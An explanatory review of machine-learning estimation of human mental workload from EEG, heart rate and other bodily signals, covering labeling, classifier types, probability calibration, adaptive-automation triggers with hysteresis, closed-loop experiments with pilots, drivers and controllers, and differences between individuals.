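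Researchers have not agreed on a standard label for workload. In *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction*, Das, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) examined 75 studies from 2015 to 2025 that applied machine learning to workload. Forty-one (54.7%) used what they call objective labels, mainly the difficulty set for the task or performance. Twenty-one (28%) used self-reports, which they describe as retrospective. The other 13 used rules or clustering, analysed self-reports and objective labels separately, or merged them into one label.

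The review found average accuracies of 85.6% for models tested on the people whose data they were trained on and 80.3% for models tested on unseen operators. The two averages come from different studies with different tasks and labels, so the gap between them does not measure how much accuracy falls when a model is used on a new operator. Many of the models behind the 85.6% average were trained only to separate an easy condition from a hard one, so that figure is not the rate at which they recognised overload.

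Only 11 of the 75 studies reviewed by Das and colleagues ran their models in real time, and seven tested a closed loop with people. The other 64 analysed recordings afterwards, when researchers can use information a live system would not yet have, such as the average heart rate for the whole session. The imbalance is large, although the reviewers may have missed some live systems because they searched only one database and then followed up citations.

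### Linear classifiers, support vector machines and deep networks

A linear classifier needs the least data because it has only one weight for each feature, plus a constant. It is also the easiest to inspect, because an engineer can work out how much each feature contributed to a score, although a weight can be misleading when two features rise and fall together. The method is still in use. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) describes linear workload classifiers fitted to individual people, using theta and alpha features from one-second windows.

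A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. The boundary can be curved, so an SVM can learn that a high heart rate matters only when theta is also high. Zhang and colleagues had 1,080 windows from each participant, and their SVM variant, which also used its own earlier outputs, sorted workload into five levels with about 80% accuracy. With a curved boundary, no single weight shows how much a feature matters, so the usual way to inspect the model is to change an input and see how the output changes.

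Deep networks pass the data through many layers of adjustable calculations and can learn their own features from the signal, but they usually need far more examples. Bhagat Smith and Adams (2024), in *Workload Estimation for Unknown Tasks*, cite a rule of thumb of 5,000 examples per class for training a deep network from scratch. If each example is a non-overlapping ten-second window, that requires almost 14 hours of recording at each workload level.

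The advantage of deep networks varies greatly between studies. *Enhanced Accuracy for Multiclass Mental Workload Detection Using Long Short-Term Memory* used fNIRS data from 15 people, and its deep network identified four workload levels with 89% accuracy, compared with 54% for an SVM. In the smart-glasses study, which tested models on people whose data were not used in training, deep networks and an SVM all scored between 36% and 38% on three levels, little better than guessing.

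Training a large network on unlabelled brain recordings before adapting it to a particular task can reduce the need for labelled data. *NeuralBench* (Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2026) compared such pretrained networks with smaller ones on 36 EEG tasks, including a workload task with 29 people. Overall, the pretrained networks were only marginally better. The best had 69 million parameters, while another network that did nearly as well had 150,000 and no pretraining. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), most models scored between 0.36 and 0.50 on a three-level workload task where chance is 0.33. Some designers are therefore making networks smaller, as in *FOCUS* (2026), a lightweight model for EEG workload.

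Large language models offer another way to inspect estimates because they can explain them in words. *GazeMind* gives GPT-4o a table of eye movements, rules for the task, a profile of the user from a short calibration session, and three similar labelled examples from other people. It reached 63% accuracy on unseen users. Most of the improvement came from the labelled examples, without which accuracy was 49%. Its explanations are easy to read, but a language model can give a plausible reason that played no part in its answer.

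### From a score to a probability

The smoothed index of 0.63 in the worked example is a class score, not a 63% chance of high workload. A higher score means stronger evidence for the high-load class, and a linear score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, about 70% of the windows to which it assigns a 70% probability of high load should have the high-load label. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called probability calibration, and it is separate from the calibration session that fits a model to an operator.

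To measure it, researchers sort a model's *N* predictions into groups $B_m$ with similar confidence, the probability that the model gives to the class it has chosen. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares average confidence with accuracy in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then makes 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The first group is 15 percentage points too confident and the second is exactly calibrated, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends also checking the worst-calibrated group when mistakes have serious consequences, because an average can hide a large error.

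A more accurate model can give less well-calibrated probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI* (Suurmeijer, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) compared EEG classifiers that recognise imagined movements. On three of four datasets, a small deep network was more accurate than a linear classifier but had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) and tended to be overconfident. Another classifier, which compared patterns of activity across the electrodes, was underconfident. To correct this, the team used temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme without changing which class is most probable. The ECE fell from 0.186 to 0.066 on one dataset, but the improvement was small on the other three.

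These results come from imagined movements and may not carry over to workload. Simple models can also be less well calibrated than complex ones. In *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (2025), a classifier of the same pattern-comparing kind had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.41, against 0.22 for a small deep network.

Even a well-calibrated model can give wrong probabilities when it moves from the calibration session to real work. Suppose operators were under high load for half of the session, and the model correctly assigned a 70% probability of high load to a certain pattern of signals. If high load occurs only 10% of the time during an ordinary shift, and the signals behave the same way at each load level, the same pattern implies only about a 21% probability of high load.

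## How does the estimate control automation, and does that help?

Adaptive automation works rather like a thermostat. It compares the workload estimate with a target range and gives or withdraws aid to keep the estimate within that range. Each change in aid affects the workload that the system estimates next. The trigger is the rule that turns an estimate into a change of automation. Feedback is negative when the change pushes workload back towards the target range, and positive when it pushes workload further away, for example by giving more work to an operator who already has too much.

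Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, built a negative-feedback loop for 24 US Army aviators working on the MATB. When the workload score rose above an upper threshold, the system automated one of the four subtasks. When the score fell below a lower threshold, the system returned one to the aviator. In each case, it chose the subtask whose transfer was expected to help most. The system took the score from a model of the task covering all 192 combinations of subtasks, rather than from physiological measurements. It could also project the load five seconds ahead because the scenario, unlike a real flight, was fixed in advance.

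In half of the sessions, the system imposed each change. In the other half, it only proposed one by colouring a switch that the aviator could press or ignore. Aviators who made the changes themselves understood the situation better, with average scores on questions about it of 0.82 and 0.85 out of 1 in the two voluntary conditions, against 0.57 and 0.70 in the two forced ones. Part of this gap may come from the questions, because one was about which subtasks the machine had taken over, and people tend to remember pressing a switch.

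The comparison with a thermostat is limited because operators also adjust to the task, trying harder when it gets difficult and easing off when help arrives. *The role of operator state assessment in adaptive automation*, a Dutch report, warns that if the task environment adapts to the operator at the same time, the combined system is likely to become unstable.

### Why automation flickers

A trigger with a single threshold tends to make automation switch on and off in quick succession. One cause is random error in the estimate, which averaging reduces, but the rapid switching can also occur when the estimate is perfect.

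Suppose an operator's workload is 0.6 without aid and 0.4 with it, the threshold is 0.5, and the index is a 30-second average of workload. The aid comes on, and after 15 seconds the index has fallen to 0.5, so the aid goes off. The workload returns to 0.6, and 15 seconds later the aid comes on again. The aid will keep switching on or off every 15 seconds for as long as the traffic stays the same.

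*What to Automate*, a 2013 paper on adaptive systems, notes that changing the level of automation can temporarily lower the operator's performance, so the harm from frequent switching may outweigh the benefit of the aid. But frequent switching is not always harmful. Prinzel (1998), in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, describes two small experiments in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control on a fixed schedule. In both, people tracked better with 15-second cycles than with 30- or 60-second ones, although in one of them, with nine participants, they also rated their workload higher. Tracking is easy to resume because everything the person needs is on the screen. Performance would probably suffer more at each change for a controller who has to rebuild a mental picture of the traffic.

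The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for switching on and switching off. If *H* is the upper threshold, *L* the lower one, and *a* is 1 when the aid is on and 0 when it is off, the rule is

$$a(t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } W(t)>H\\ 0 & \text{if } W(t)<L\\ a(t-1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The automation stays as it is while the estimate is between the thresholds. With *H* at 0.55 and *L* at 0.45, the automation in the example would change about every 22 seconds instead of every 15. With *L* below 0.4, the aid would stay on until the traffic eased. Ruling out this kind of cycling requires a gap between the thresholds at least as large as the drop in workload that the aid produces. Raising *H* also delays the aid. If workload jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, a 30-second average takes 15 seconds to reach 0.5 and 17.5 to reach 0.55. With *H* at 0.55, an operator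 whose workload settles at 0.52 would never get any aid.

Kohlmorgen, Dornhege and colleagues (2007), in *Improving Human Performance in a Real Operating Environment*, set both thresholds from each driver's own data in an experiment on a German highway. The thresholds were meant to mark the ends of the range of scores that were about equally likely under high and low load. The software found the single threshold with the best accuracy, then the lowest and highest thresholds that were nearly as accurate. It tried several definitions of "nearly", from 90% of the best accuracy upwards, and kept the pair that worked best together. When a score fell between the two thresholds, the system kept its previous state, because the team reasoned that workload changes slowly compared with an estimate that arrives five times a second.

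Another remedy is to wait for several high readings in a row. Suppose a system takes a separate reading every ten seconds, and 10% of readings are wrongly high during quiet work. Requiring three high readings in a row instead of one reduces false activations from about one every 100 seconds to about one every three hours. But if 80% of readings are high during real overload, the average wait for aid rises from 12.5 seconds to about 48. These figures also assume that the errors are unrelated. Overlapping windows share most of their data, so a second and third high reading may add little information.

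### Events, performance and physiology

Systems can trigger automation using events or the operator's performance instead of bodily signals. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006) reviews these alternatives. Triggers based on events, such as the appearance of a threat, fit well with established military tactics. Triggers based on performance reflect how the operator is coping, but critics object that they need a massive database of how operators normally perform.

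They also need measurable performance. Zhou and Liao (2022), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, consider people who inspect images of construction sites for hazards. Inspectors may not visibly respond for some time, and during real work nobody knows straight away whether they have missed a hazard.

Zhou and Liao still think that performance, not workload, should control the aid, because the system is meant to find hazards and reducing workload may not help with that. For example, drivers find driving with adaptive cruise control less effortful, but may also become less vigilant. In a 2009 experiment that Zhou and Liao cite, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser gave people aid according to how well they detected changes on a display. Their workload was lower and their awareness of the situation was better than with no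 aid or constant aid. Because performance is not directly visible in hazard recognition, Zhou and Liao propose predicting it from EEG. They recorded EEG from 70 construction workers judging photographs, but analysed the data afterwards and did not test a system that triggers aid in real time.

Bodily signals do not depend on visible performance, but *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop*, a 2019 paper on robot operators, cautions that their link to performance may be poorly specified. Without a clear link, it is hard to choose a threshold. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, a study of warship operations, observes that researchers commonly justify reallocating work by saying that workload is "too high or too low", but find it difficult to define this concretely.

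### The first loops driven by brain activity

Much of the later EEG work grew out of a system that Pope, Bogart and Bartolome built in 1995, which Prinzel describes in detail. It switched tasks between manual and automatic control according to an engagement index,

$$E = \frac{20\,\beta}{\alpha+\theta}$$

where the Greek letters stand for EEG power in the beta, alpha and theta bands. The index should rise as a person becomes more absorbed in a task, but engagement is not quite the same as workload. Theta power over the front of the head rises with load, whereas in this formula a rise in theta, measured further back, lowers the index.

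Pope and colleagues used the loop to choose among several candidate indices. Under negative feedback, a good index should make the automation switch often and regularly, because each switch reverses the condition that caused it. Under positive feedback, it should switch less often and less regularly. The index above showed the clearest contrast between the two conditions. This was evidence that the index responded to the task, but it did not show that the automation helped anyone.

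The original trigger used the slope of the index. It automated a task whenever engagement was rising, even if engagement was still very low. A later version used an individual threshold, comparing the index with the person's average at rest.

Prinzel then tested whether the timing of the automation mattered. Thirty-six students did the MATB's tracking task in two 16-minute sessions, one with negative and one with positive feedback, while counting occasional high tones. For 12 of them, their own EEG switched the tracking task between manual and automatic control. The software averaged the index over 20 seconds, updated it every two seconds and compared it with a single threshold. With negative feedback, the task switched 69 times per session on average, or about once every 14 seconds.

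Another 12 students formed a yoked control group, in which each student received the same schedule that one member of the EEG group had experienced. The number of switches and the time in each mode were therefore the same, but the timing did not depend on the student's own brain activity. The last 12 had random schedules with a similar number of switches. If frequent changes alone had produced the benefit, all three groups should have done equally well.

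Average tracking error over both sessions was 8.6 in the EEG group, 11.1 in the yoked group and 10.5 in the random group. NASA-TLX ratings averaged 64 in the EEG group and about 88 in each of the other two. The EEG group's advantage came mainly from the session with negative feedback.

Prinzel also measured the P300, a brain response that appears about 300 milliseconds after a rare tone and usually shrinks when another task leaves less capacity for the tones. With negative feedback, the P300 was twice as large in the EEG group as in the other two groups. The trigger did not use the P300, so this result is more independent evidence than a change in the engagement index would have been.

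However, the experiment had no group that did the task without automation. A schedule copied from another person can return the task at a bad moment, and may be worse than no aid. The results therefore support timing the aid by the person's own EEG rather than someone else's, but they don't show how either compares with manual control.

Bailey and colleagues used the same index and another yoked group, and found no significant effect on performance. Their 40 participants had to monitor an automated system for failures and manage resources as well as track a target. Participants prone to complacency about automation were more aware of the situation when their own EEG controlled the tracking task, but their scores did not improve. Because participants divided their attention between three tasks, they may have gained less from help with one of them. The sample was also small for the number of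 subgroups, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, its result makes the large differences in Prinzel's experiment harder to generalise.

In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues let participants automate the tracking task for ten seconds at a time by pressing a button. These participants reported higher workload than those whose EEG triggered the automation, and this was the only significant difference between the two groups. Choosing when to accept help is itself a task, and that drawback has to be weighed against the better understanding that the Army aviators showed when they made the switches.

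### Drivers and heart rates

The highway experiment by Kohlmorgen and colleagues tested the loop outside the laboratory. Seventeen people drove at about 100 kilometres an hour in ordinary daytime traffic. Every 7.5 seconds they heard the German word for "left" or "right" and pressed a matching button, a task meant to simulate responding to messages from the car. In alternate two-minute blocks they also had a harder task, either counting down silently in steps of 27 or following one of two voices speaking at once.

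Each driver first completed a session without aid. During a break of about half an hour, the software used data from that session to choose the electrodes, frequency band, averaging time, weights and thresholds for that driver. In the next session, the system withheld the left-right messages whenever it detected high workload.

Accuracy differed greatly between drivers, even with this individual fitting. It exceeded 70% for 11 of the 17 drivers during the counting task and for 8 during the listening task, where guessing would give 50%. For one driver it was above 90% in both tasks. These figures leave out the first seconds of each block, when the averaging window still contained data from the previous block.

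The team began withholding messages only after testing the first six drivers, so 11 drivers experienced it. They responded faster on average, typically by around 100 milliseconds, or 10%, and became slower only where the estimates were poor. Kohlmorgen and colleagues calculate that responding 100 milliseconds sooner would shorten the stopping distance by 2.8 metres at that speed.

They acknowledge that most of this gain came from withholding messages at difficult times. Suppose a driver responds in 1.0 second during easy blocks and 1.2 seconds during hard ones, for an average of 1.1 seconds. If the system withholds every message in the hard blocks, the average falls to 1.0 second, although the driver is no faster. The aided session always came second, so practice may also have contributed. Postponing a message that can wait is a sensible use of a workload estimate, but the experiment does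 not show that drivers would brake sooner in an emergency.

*Adaptive function allocation stabilization and a comparison of trigger types*, a 2013 paper from the same line of work as Amit Lagu's dissertation, compares heart rate with performance as a trigger. Adaptive automation improved performance on the main task by an average of 6% and had no effect on the secondary task. Heart rate caused many more reallocations than performance did. The level of automation had not settled after 30 minutes. The paper takes this as a sign that adaptation remains useful over longer periods, but it could also mean that the loop was still hunting for a stable level.

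The number of reallocations depends partly on where the designer puts each threshold, so a higher count does not prove that heart rate is the worse signal. The effect on errors depended on the kind of aid. In Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, pairing a heart-rate trigger with "partial transformation" led to nearly 114% more errors than the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another. In partial transformation, the system changes part of a task instead of taking over all of it. Frequent reallocations may do more harm when each one leaves the operator with a slightly different task.

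### Twelve student controllers

*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* tested a loop in a more realistic job, with 12 student controllers in Toulouse who already knew the simulator well. Their individual thresholds, set from the two practice runs, averaged 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.07 between students. The trigger used one threshold per student and relied on the 30-second average to keep the automation from switching on and off too rapidly.

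Each student then worked through two 15-minute scenarios in random order. The EEG could switch the aid on in one scenario, while in the other the system recorded the index but did not change the display. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five. The team excluded the five-minute transition when comparing light and heavy traffic.

| Comparison | Result | *p* |
|---|---|---|
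| Number of activations, heavy against light traffic | more in heavy traffic | 0.04 |
| Response times, with aid against without | faster with aid | 0.045 |
| NASA-TLX rating, with aid against without | no significant change | 0.068 |
| EEG index without aid, heavy against light traffic | higher in heavy traffic | 0.03 |
| EEG index with aid, heavy against light traffic | no significant difference | 0.65 |
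| EEG index in heavy traffic, with aid against without | lower with aid | 0.04 |
| EEG index in light traffic, with aid against without | no significant difference | 0.95 |

A *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. The usual cut-off is 0.05, but with seven tests the chance that at least one will fall below it by chance is well above 5%. A strict correction would lower the cut-off to about 0.007, and none of these results would meet it. We would expect this pattern if the system worked, but 12 people are too few to establish it.

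The measure combined seven response times, such as how long a student took to hand an aircraft to the next sector or display its route, and adjusted them for the number of aircraft handled. The students were faster with the aid, but the simplest explanation is that the display was better, since showing fewer irrelevant aircraft may speed up anyone's work at any time. Without a yoked group or a condition with aid at random times, the experiment cannot show that the EEG was a good basis for timing the aid.

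The fall in the EEG index is also hard to interpret, because the same index triggered the aid and measured its effect. The aid removed aircraft and alarms from view, which could have changed the students' visual activity and alpha power without changing their workload by the same amount. If the index was responding partly to the display, the same error would affect both uses. The paper also shows one student's index falling after the aid came on, but an index that has just risen above a threshold will often fall anyway, because some of the rise was random.

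The students' own ratings, which could have provided a separate check, moved in the expected direction, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.068). Each rating covered a whole scenario, including the light traffic, so a benefit confined to the heavy traffic would have been diluted. The paper's discussion treats the ratings as confirmation of lower workload, which this result does not justify.

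In the nearest earlier test, which was even smaller, Abbass and colleagues (2014) used EEG and traffic measures together to adapt the display of four air traffic control experts. According to the Toulouse paper, the experts felt that they performed better with the adaptation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Use in late 2026

There is little public evidence of any cockpit, control room or car in regular service that reallocates tasks according to a workload estimate based on bodily signals. Vogl and colleagues used a task model for their Army aviators because they consider turning noisy bodily signals into usable commands "technically infeasible" at present. The loops in Toulouse and on the German highway ran in real time, so the obstacle is better described as poor reliability across people and conditions. In another Army-funded project, still at the concept stage,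 Mills, Olko and colleagues propose support that responds to each user's own physiological signals and appears only when performance or mental state declines (*Advancing Human-AI Configurations Using Physiological Data to Trigger Adaptive Automation*, 2025).

Drowsiness and gaze monitors are closer to everyday use than workload estimators and easy to confuse with them, but neither measures how much mental capacity a person has left. A drowsiness monitor detects signs that a person is falling asleep, such as drooping eyelids or erratic steering, and a gaze monitor tracks where the person is looking. An alert pilot who is looking at the right instrument can still be overloaded. Air-Guardian, an eye-tracking system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assists pilots when their attention wavers. A *Forbes* article summarised in MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond* reported in June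 2026 that the system had reduced flight risk in tests.

Demand for help with workload is growing as pilots prepare to direct drones from their own aircraft. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force warned on 1 December that the mental load was already overwhelming operators. Cropsey called for interfaces that make complex situations simple. Past proposals have ranged from three to eight drones for each crewed fighter, and the Air Force aims to bring the first of these drones into service around the end of the decade.

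## How differently do people respond to the same load?

Two operators doing the same task can produce very different signals. Their resting levels may differ, and so may the size or even the direction of their responses. A signal that responds strongly in one operator may also hardly respond in the other. A simplified formula separates these differences. For operator *i* and signal *j*, such as heart rate or pupil size, the reading at time *t* is

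$$x_{ij}(t) = r_{ij} + b_{ij}\,L(t) + d_{ij}(t) + e_{ij}(t)$$

Here *r* is the operator's resting level for that signal, *L* is the taskload, and *b* is the response to one unit of taskload. The term *d* is slow drift unrelated to the task, and *e* is momentary error. For each signal, the simplest group model uses the same *r* and *b* for every operator and ignores *d*.

### Different resting levels

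Suppose operator A's pupils measure 3.0 mm at rest and 3.4 mm under overload, while operator B's measure 4.0 mm and 4.3 mm. A group model might set its threshold at 3.7 mm, close to the average of the four values. A would then get no aid even when overloaded, and B would get aid all the time. No other shared threshold would work, because it would have to be below 3.4 mm to help A and at least 4.0 mm to avoid aiding B at rest.

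Subtracting each person's resting level solves this problem. Overload widens A's pupils by 0.4 mm and B's by 0.3 mm, so a threshold of 0.2 mm above rest works for both. But the resting measurement must still apply during the task. A resting pupil size recorded in a dim briefing room would be wrong in a bright cockpit.

### Responses in opposite directions

Subtracting the resting level does not correct for differences in *b* between people. Suppose a harder task raises a signal by 0.5 units on average, and people's true responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. A response of zero is then one standard deviation below the average, so the signal falls in about 16% of people, or about six people in a study of 40.

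The study would still find a highly significant average effect. For *n* people with an average response *m* and a standard deviation *s*, the usual test statistic is

$$t = \frac{m}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

If the researchers measure each response without error, *t* is 6.3, and a value that large would have a probability of less than one in a million if there were no real effect. Recruiting more people increases *t* but does not change the proportion of people whose signal falls.

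| Average response divided by its standard deviation | People whose signal falls | *t* with 40 people | *t* with 160 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 16% | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 2% | 12.6 | 25.3 |

A *t* of 6.3 can therefore mean that the signal falls in 16% of people or in 31%. In a closed loop, a reversed response would turn the intended negative feedback into positive feedback, so the operator would get aid during quiet periods and lose it as the work became harder.

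Reversed responses also appear in real data. In *Beyond performance* (Darvishi-Bayazi, Law and colleagues, 2023), 24 volunteers learned basic instrument flying in a simulator. In the medium manoeuvres, they changed either altitude or heading and then reversed the change. In the hard ones, they changed both at once. Average theta power over the front of the head rose reliably from medium to hard, but theta power fell in 6 of the 24 volunteers, while heart rate rose in all of them.

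The true proportion of reversed theta responses is probably lower than 6 in 24. Each person flew only about five 90-second manoeuvres at each level, so random error could have turned a small rise into an apparent fall. The heart-rate result may also be less useful than it looks, because some of the rise may have come from physical effort. The volunteers moved the controls more during the hard manoeuvres, and heart rate was more closely related to this movement than to any other measure.

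A fall in theta could also mean that someone has stopped trying. The 12 volunteers with the largest increases in theta lost less accuracy on the hard manoeuvres than the other 12. Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues suggest that some students withdraw effort when a task is too demanding. Low theta, like a shrinking fNIRS response, may therefore indicate overload.

### Different signals in different people

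The flight data also allow a rough check on whether people who respond strongly in one signal respond strongly in another. Of the 12 volunteers with the largest increases in theta, five were among the 12 with the smallest increases in heart rate. We would expect six if the two responses were unrelated. A person's theta response therefore barely predicted their heart rate response, which fits the finding by Matthews and colleagues that workload measures do not share a general factor.

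This makes a group model less sensitive even when it combines several signals. For example, one operator's heart rate might rise under load by twice the standard deviation of its random error, while theta does not change. In a second operator, theta might rise by the same amount while heart rate does not change. A group model that averages the two standardised signals would halve the response in both operators but reduce the random error only by a factor of about 1.4. A random high-load reading would then exceed a random low-load one 84% of the time, compared with 92% using only the signal that responds in that operator.

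### When a group result applies to one person

The psychologist Peter Molenaar used ergodicity, a concept from physics, to explain when findings about a group also apply to its members. If a process is ergodic, measuring many people once gives the same statistical picture as measuring one person many times. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, describe two conditions for this, homogeneity and stationarity. Homogeneity means that everyone has the same average, variability and relationships between measures. Stationarity means that these properties stay the same over time. To meet these conditions in the formula above, *r* and *b* would have to be equal for all operators, the errors would have to follow the same pattern, and there could be no drift.

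Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, argue that psychological processes rarely meet such conditions. When they do not, a relationship across people can even be the reverse of the relationship within each person. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, illustrate this with typing. Skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, so across people, faster typing goes with fewer mistakes. But each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual. Applying the group relationship to a beginner would lead to the wrong conclusion that typing faster would reduce their errors.

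A workload estimator could go wrong in the same way. If the fittest controllers in the training data happened to work the busiest sectors, heavier traffic would be associated with lower heart rates across the group, even though each controller's heart rate rose with traffic. Differences in resting heart rate can cause this reversal even if everyone responds to load identically.

Fisher and colleagues compared correlations across people with correlations within each person in six datasets. Five contained repeated ratings of mood or symptoms. The sixth, from a sleep study of 69 people, most of whom had post-traumatic stress disorder, panic disorder or both, included heart rate and the part of its variability that follows breathing. The correlation between these two measures averaged −0.39 across people and −0.35 within them, so the group result was a good guide to the average person. But the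 correlations varied more between individuals (standard deviation 0.22) than between repeated snapshots of the group (0.08).

Over all six datasets, this spread was two to four times as wide for individuals as for groups. The ratio is less informative than it seems because it depends on group size. Chance alone makes a correlation from 69 people vary by about 0.1, and the snapshots would have agreed more closely if the groups had been larger. The differences between individuals are better evidence. When the researchers removed the influence of each reading on later ones, the average correlation within people was −0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Chance would account for a standard deviation of only about 0.03, given an average of about 900 readings per person.

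The relationship between brain activity and behaviour can also differ depending on whether it is measured across people or within one person. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) analysed brain scans of more than 4,000 children who pressed a button to show which way an arrow pointed, but had to hold back if a stop signal appeared. In many brain areas, the link between activity and reaction time across children differed from the link within a child from trial to trial, and sometimes it had the opposite sign. Part of this contrast may come from the method, because the comparison across children used the difference in activity between successful stopping and ordinary responses, whereas the analysis within children used activity on each trial.

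A group model can still work without complete ergodicity, however. In *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried reply to Fisher and colleagues that a group finding can apply to individuals once the analysis accounts for how people differ or change. A workload model could subtract each operator's resting level, correct for drift and then use the same *b* for everyone, provided that people's responses were similar enough. Heart rate in the flight simulator came closer to meeting that condition than theta did, because it at least rose in everyone.

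### Why heart rate worked for the group but not for individuals

Drift can ruin an estimate even when a model learns only from the operator's own data. In *Combining and comparing EEG, peripheral physiology and eye-related measures*, Hogervorst, Brouwer and van Erp (2014) recorded 14 people doing an n-back task with *n* from 0 to 2. Letters appeared at the same rate at every level and each required a button press, so the levels did not differ in movement or in what people saw. Each person completed four sessions, each with two two-minute blocks per level. The researchers trained an individual model on the first three sessions and tested whether it could tell 0-back from 2-back in the last, much as a live system would have to.

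In an earlier group analysis of essentially the same data, Brouwer and colleagues found that heart rate was among the measures most strongly associated with workload. But the best individual model based on heart measures was right only 61% of the time, even with three measures of heart-rate variability added. Guessing would give 50%, and EEG models reached 86%.

Hogervorst and colleagues explain the contrast by a strong fall in heart rate over the course of the experiment. Invented figures for one person show how this works:

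| Session | Heart rate in 0-back | Heart rate in 2-back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 79 |
| 2 | 73 | 76 |
| 3 | 70 | 73 |
| 4 | 67 | 70 |

The harder task adds three beats a minute in every session. The group analysis compares each person's averages, here 71.5 and 74.5. Both levels appear equally often throughout the experiment, so the drift shifts both averages by the same amount and cancels out. The drift does affect a classifier. In the first three sessions, the averages are 73 and 76, so the natural threshold is 74.5. By the fourth session, both readings are below that threshold, and the model labels every block as easy. It is right half the time, which is no better than chance, although the effect of load has not changed.

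Giving the models the time of each measurement supported this explanation. Models that combined heart, breathing and skin measures became 9 percentage points more accurate, while EEG models did not improve. But the researchers did not report this test for heart rate alone. The test sessions contained only 56 blocks across all 14 people, and 61% was the lowest score that counted as better than chance, so the ranking of the weaker signals is uncertain.

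Blink rate showed the opposite pattern. Load had no significant effect on the number of blinks in the group analysis, but individual models that used blink rate did better than chance. Hogervorst and colleagues had anticipated that a response might be consistent within each person but differ between people. If load made half the participants blink more and half blink less, the average would not change, yet blinking could still indicate each person's load. A designer who chose signals only by their average effects would have kept heart rate and rejected blink rate.

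### Why people differ

Some differences are physical. Older people tend to have smaller pupils and less variable heartbeats, and endurance training lowers the resting heart rate. Medication can change both the resting level of a signal and its response to load. Beta blockers, which many people take for high blood pressure, slow the heart and limit how much it speeds up.

Experiments probably understate these differences because they often recruit young, healthy people. *Individual Patterns of Heart Rate Variability During Prolonged Cognitive Load* (Borovkova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 students with a median age of 20. None had a history of heart disease or took psychoactive drugs, and all avoided caffeine, alcohol and intense exercise for 24 hours beforehand. Control room operators may include people in their fifties who take beta blockers and drink coffee throughout the shift.

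Expertise is different because it changes the workload itself, as with the veteran controller and the newcomer. If an expert's heart responds less to heavy traffic for this reason, a lower workload estimate is correct. The response *b* in the formula combines two steps, from taskload to workload and from workload to the signal. If heavy traffic raises an expert's workload half as much as a beginner's, the expert's *b* will be half as large even if their bodies respond to workload in the same way. Only differences in the second step cause errors in the workload estimate. An experiment that measures only taskload and bodily signals cannot separate the two steps.

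Strategy also affects how people respond to the same load. Mistry and colleagues found that brain activity and behaviour were linked differently in children who adjusted their self-control well to the task than in those who did not. Hamaker and Schuurman give another example, drawn from a study of schoolchildren by Schmitz and Skinner (1993), in which some children tried harder when they felt in control of their work while others relaxed. Likewise, one operator might put the spare capacity from an aid into the remaining tasks, while another given the same aid might ease off. Vogl and colleagues also point to differences in cognitive capacity and stress tolerance.

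People also differ in how they understand the questionnaires researchers use to check the signals. In the flight simulator study, nearly half of the volunteers read the NASA-TLX performance scale backwards and gave high numbers for good performance. The researchers left those ratings out of further analysis. If a model had been trained on them, the same number would have meant good performance for some volunteers and poor performance for others.

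### The same person on another day

An operator's responses can also change between tasks and between days. Borovkova and colleagues gave their students two long tasks, 4 to 5 weeks apart: repeatedly subtracting 7 from a three-digit number, and remembering symbols and their positions on a screen. Heart rate was below its resting level in 22 of 45 students during the early part of the subtraction task, and in 25 of 38 during the memory task.

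Heart rate changed in the same direction in both tasks for 18 of the 35 students who did both, but not for the other 17. We would expect about 17 matches if the two directions were unrelated, so a student's first result was almost useless for predicting the second. The direction of the response was evidently not a fixed trait. But the readings covered at least 15 minutes, long enough for heart rate to fall simply because the students were sitting still. Random error could also have reversed the direction for students whose heart rate hardly changed.

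The task changed along with the day, so the study cannot show how much of the inconsistency came from the change of day. Task alone can make a difference. Schroeder (2025), in *Measurement Criteria for Neurophysiological Monitoring and Neuroadaptive Interfaces*, recorded 80 people across four datasets and found that the usual bodily measures of workload behaved differently in the n-back task and the MATB. To isolate the effect of the day, the same people would have to repeat the same task on many days.

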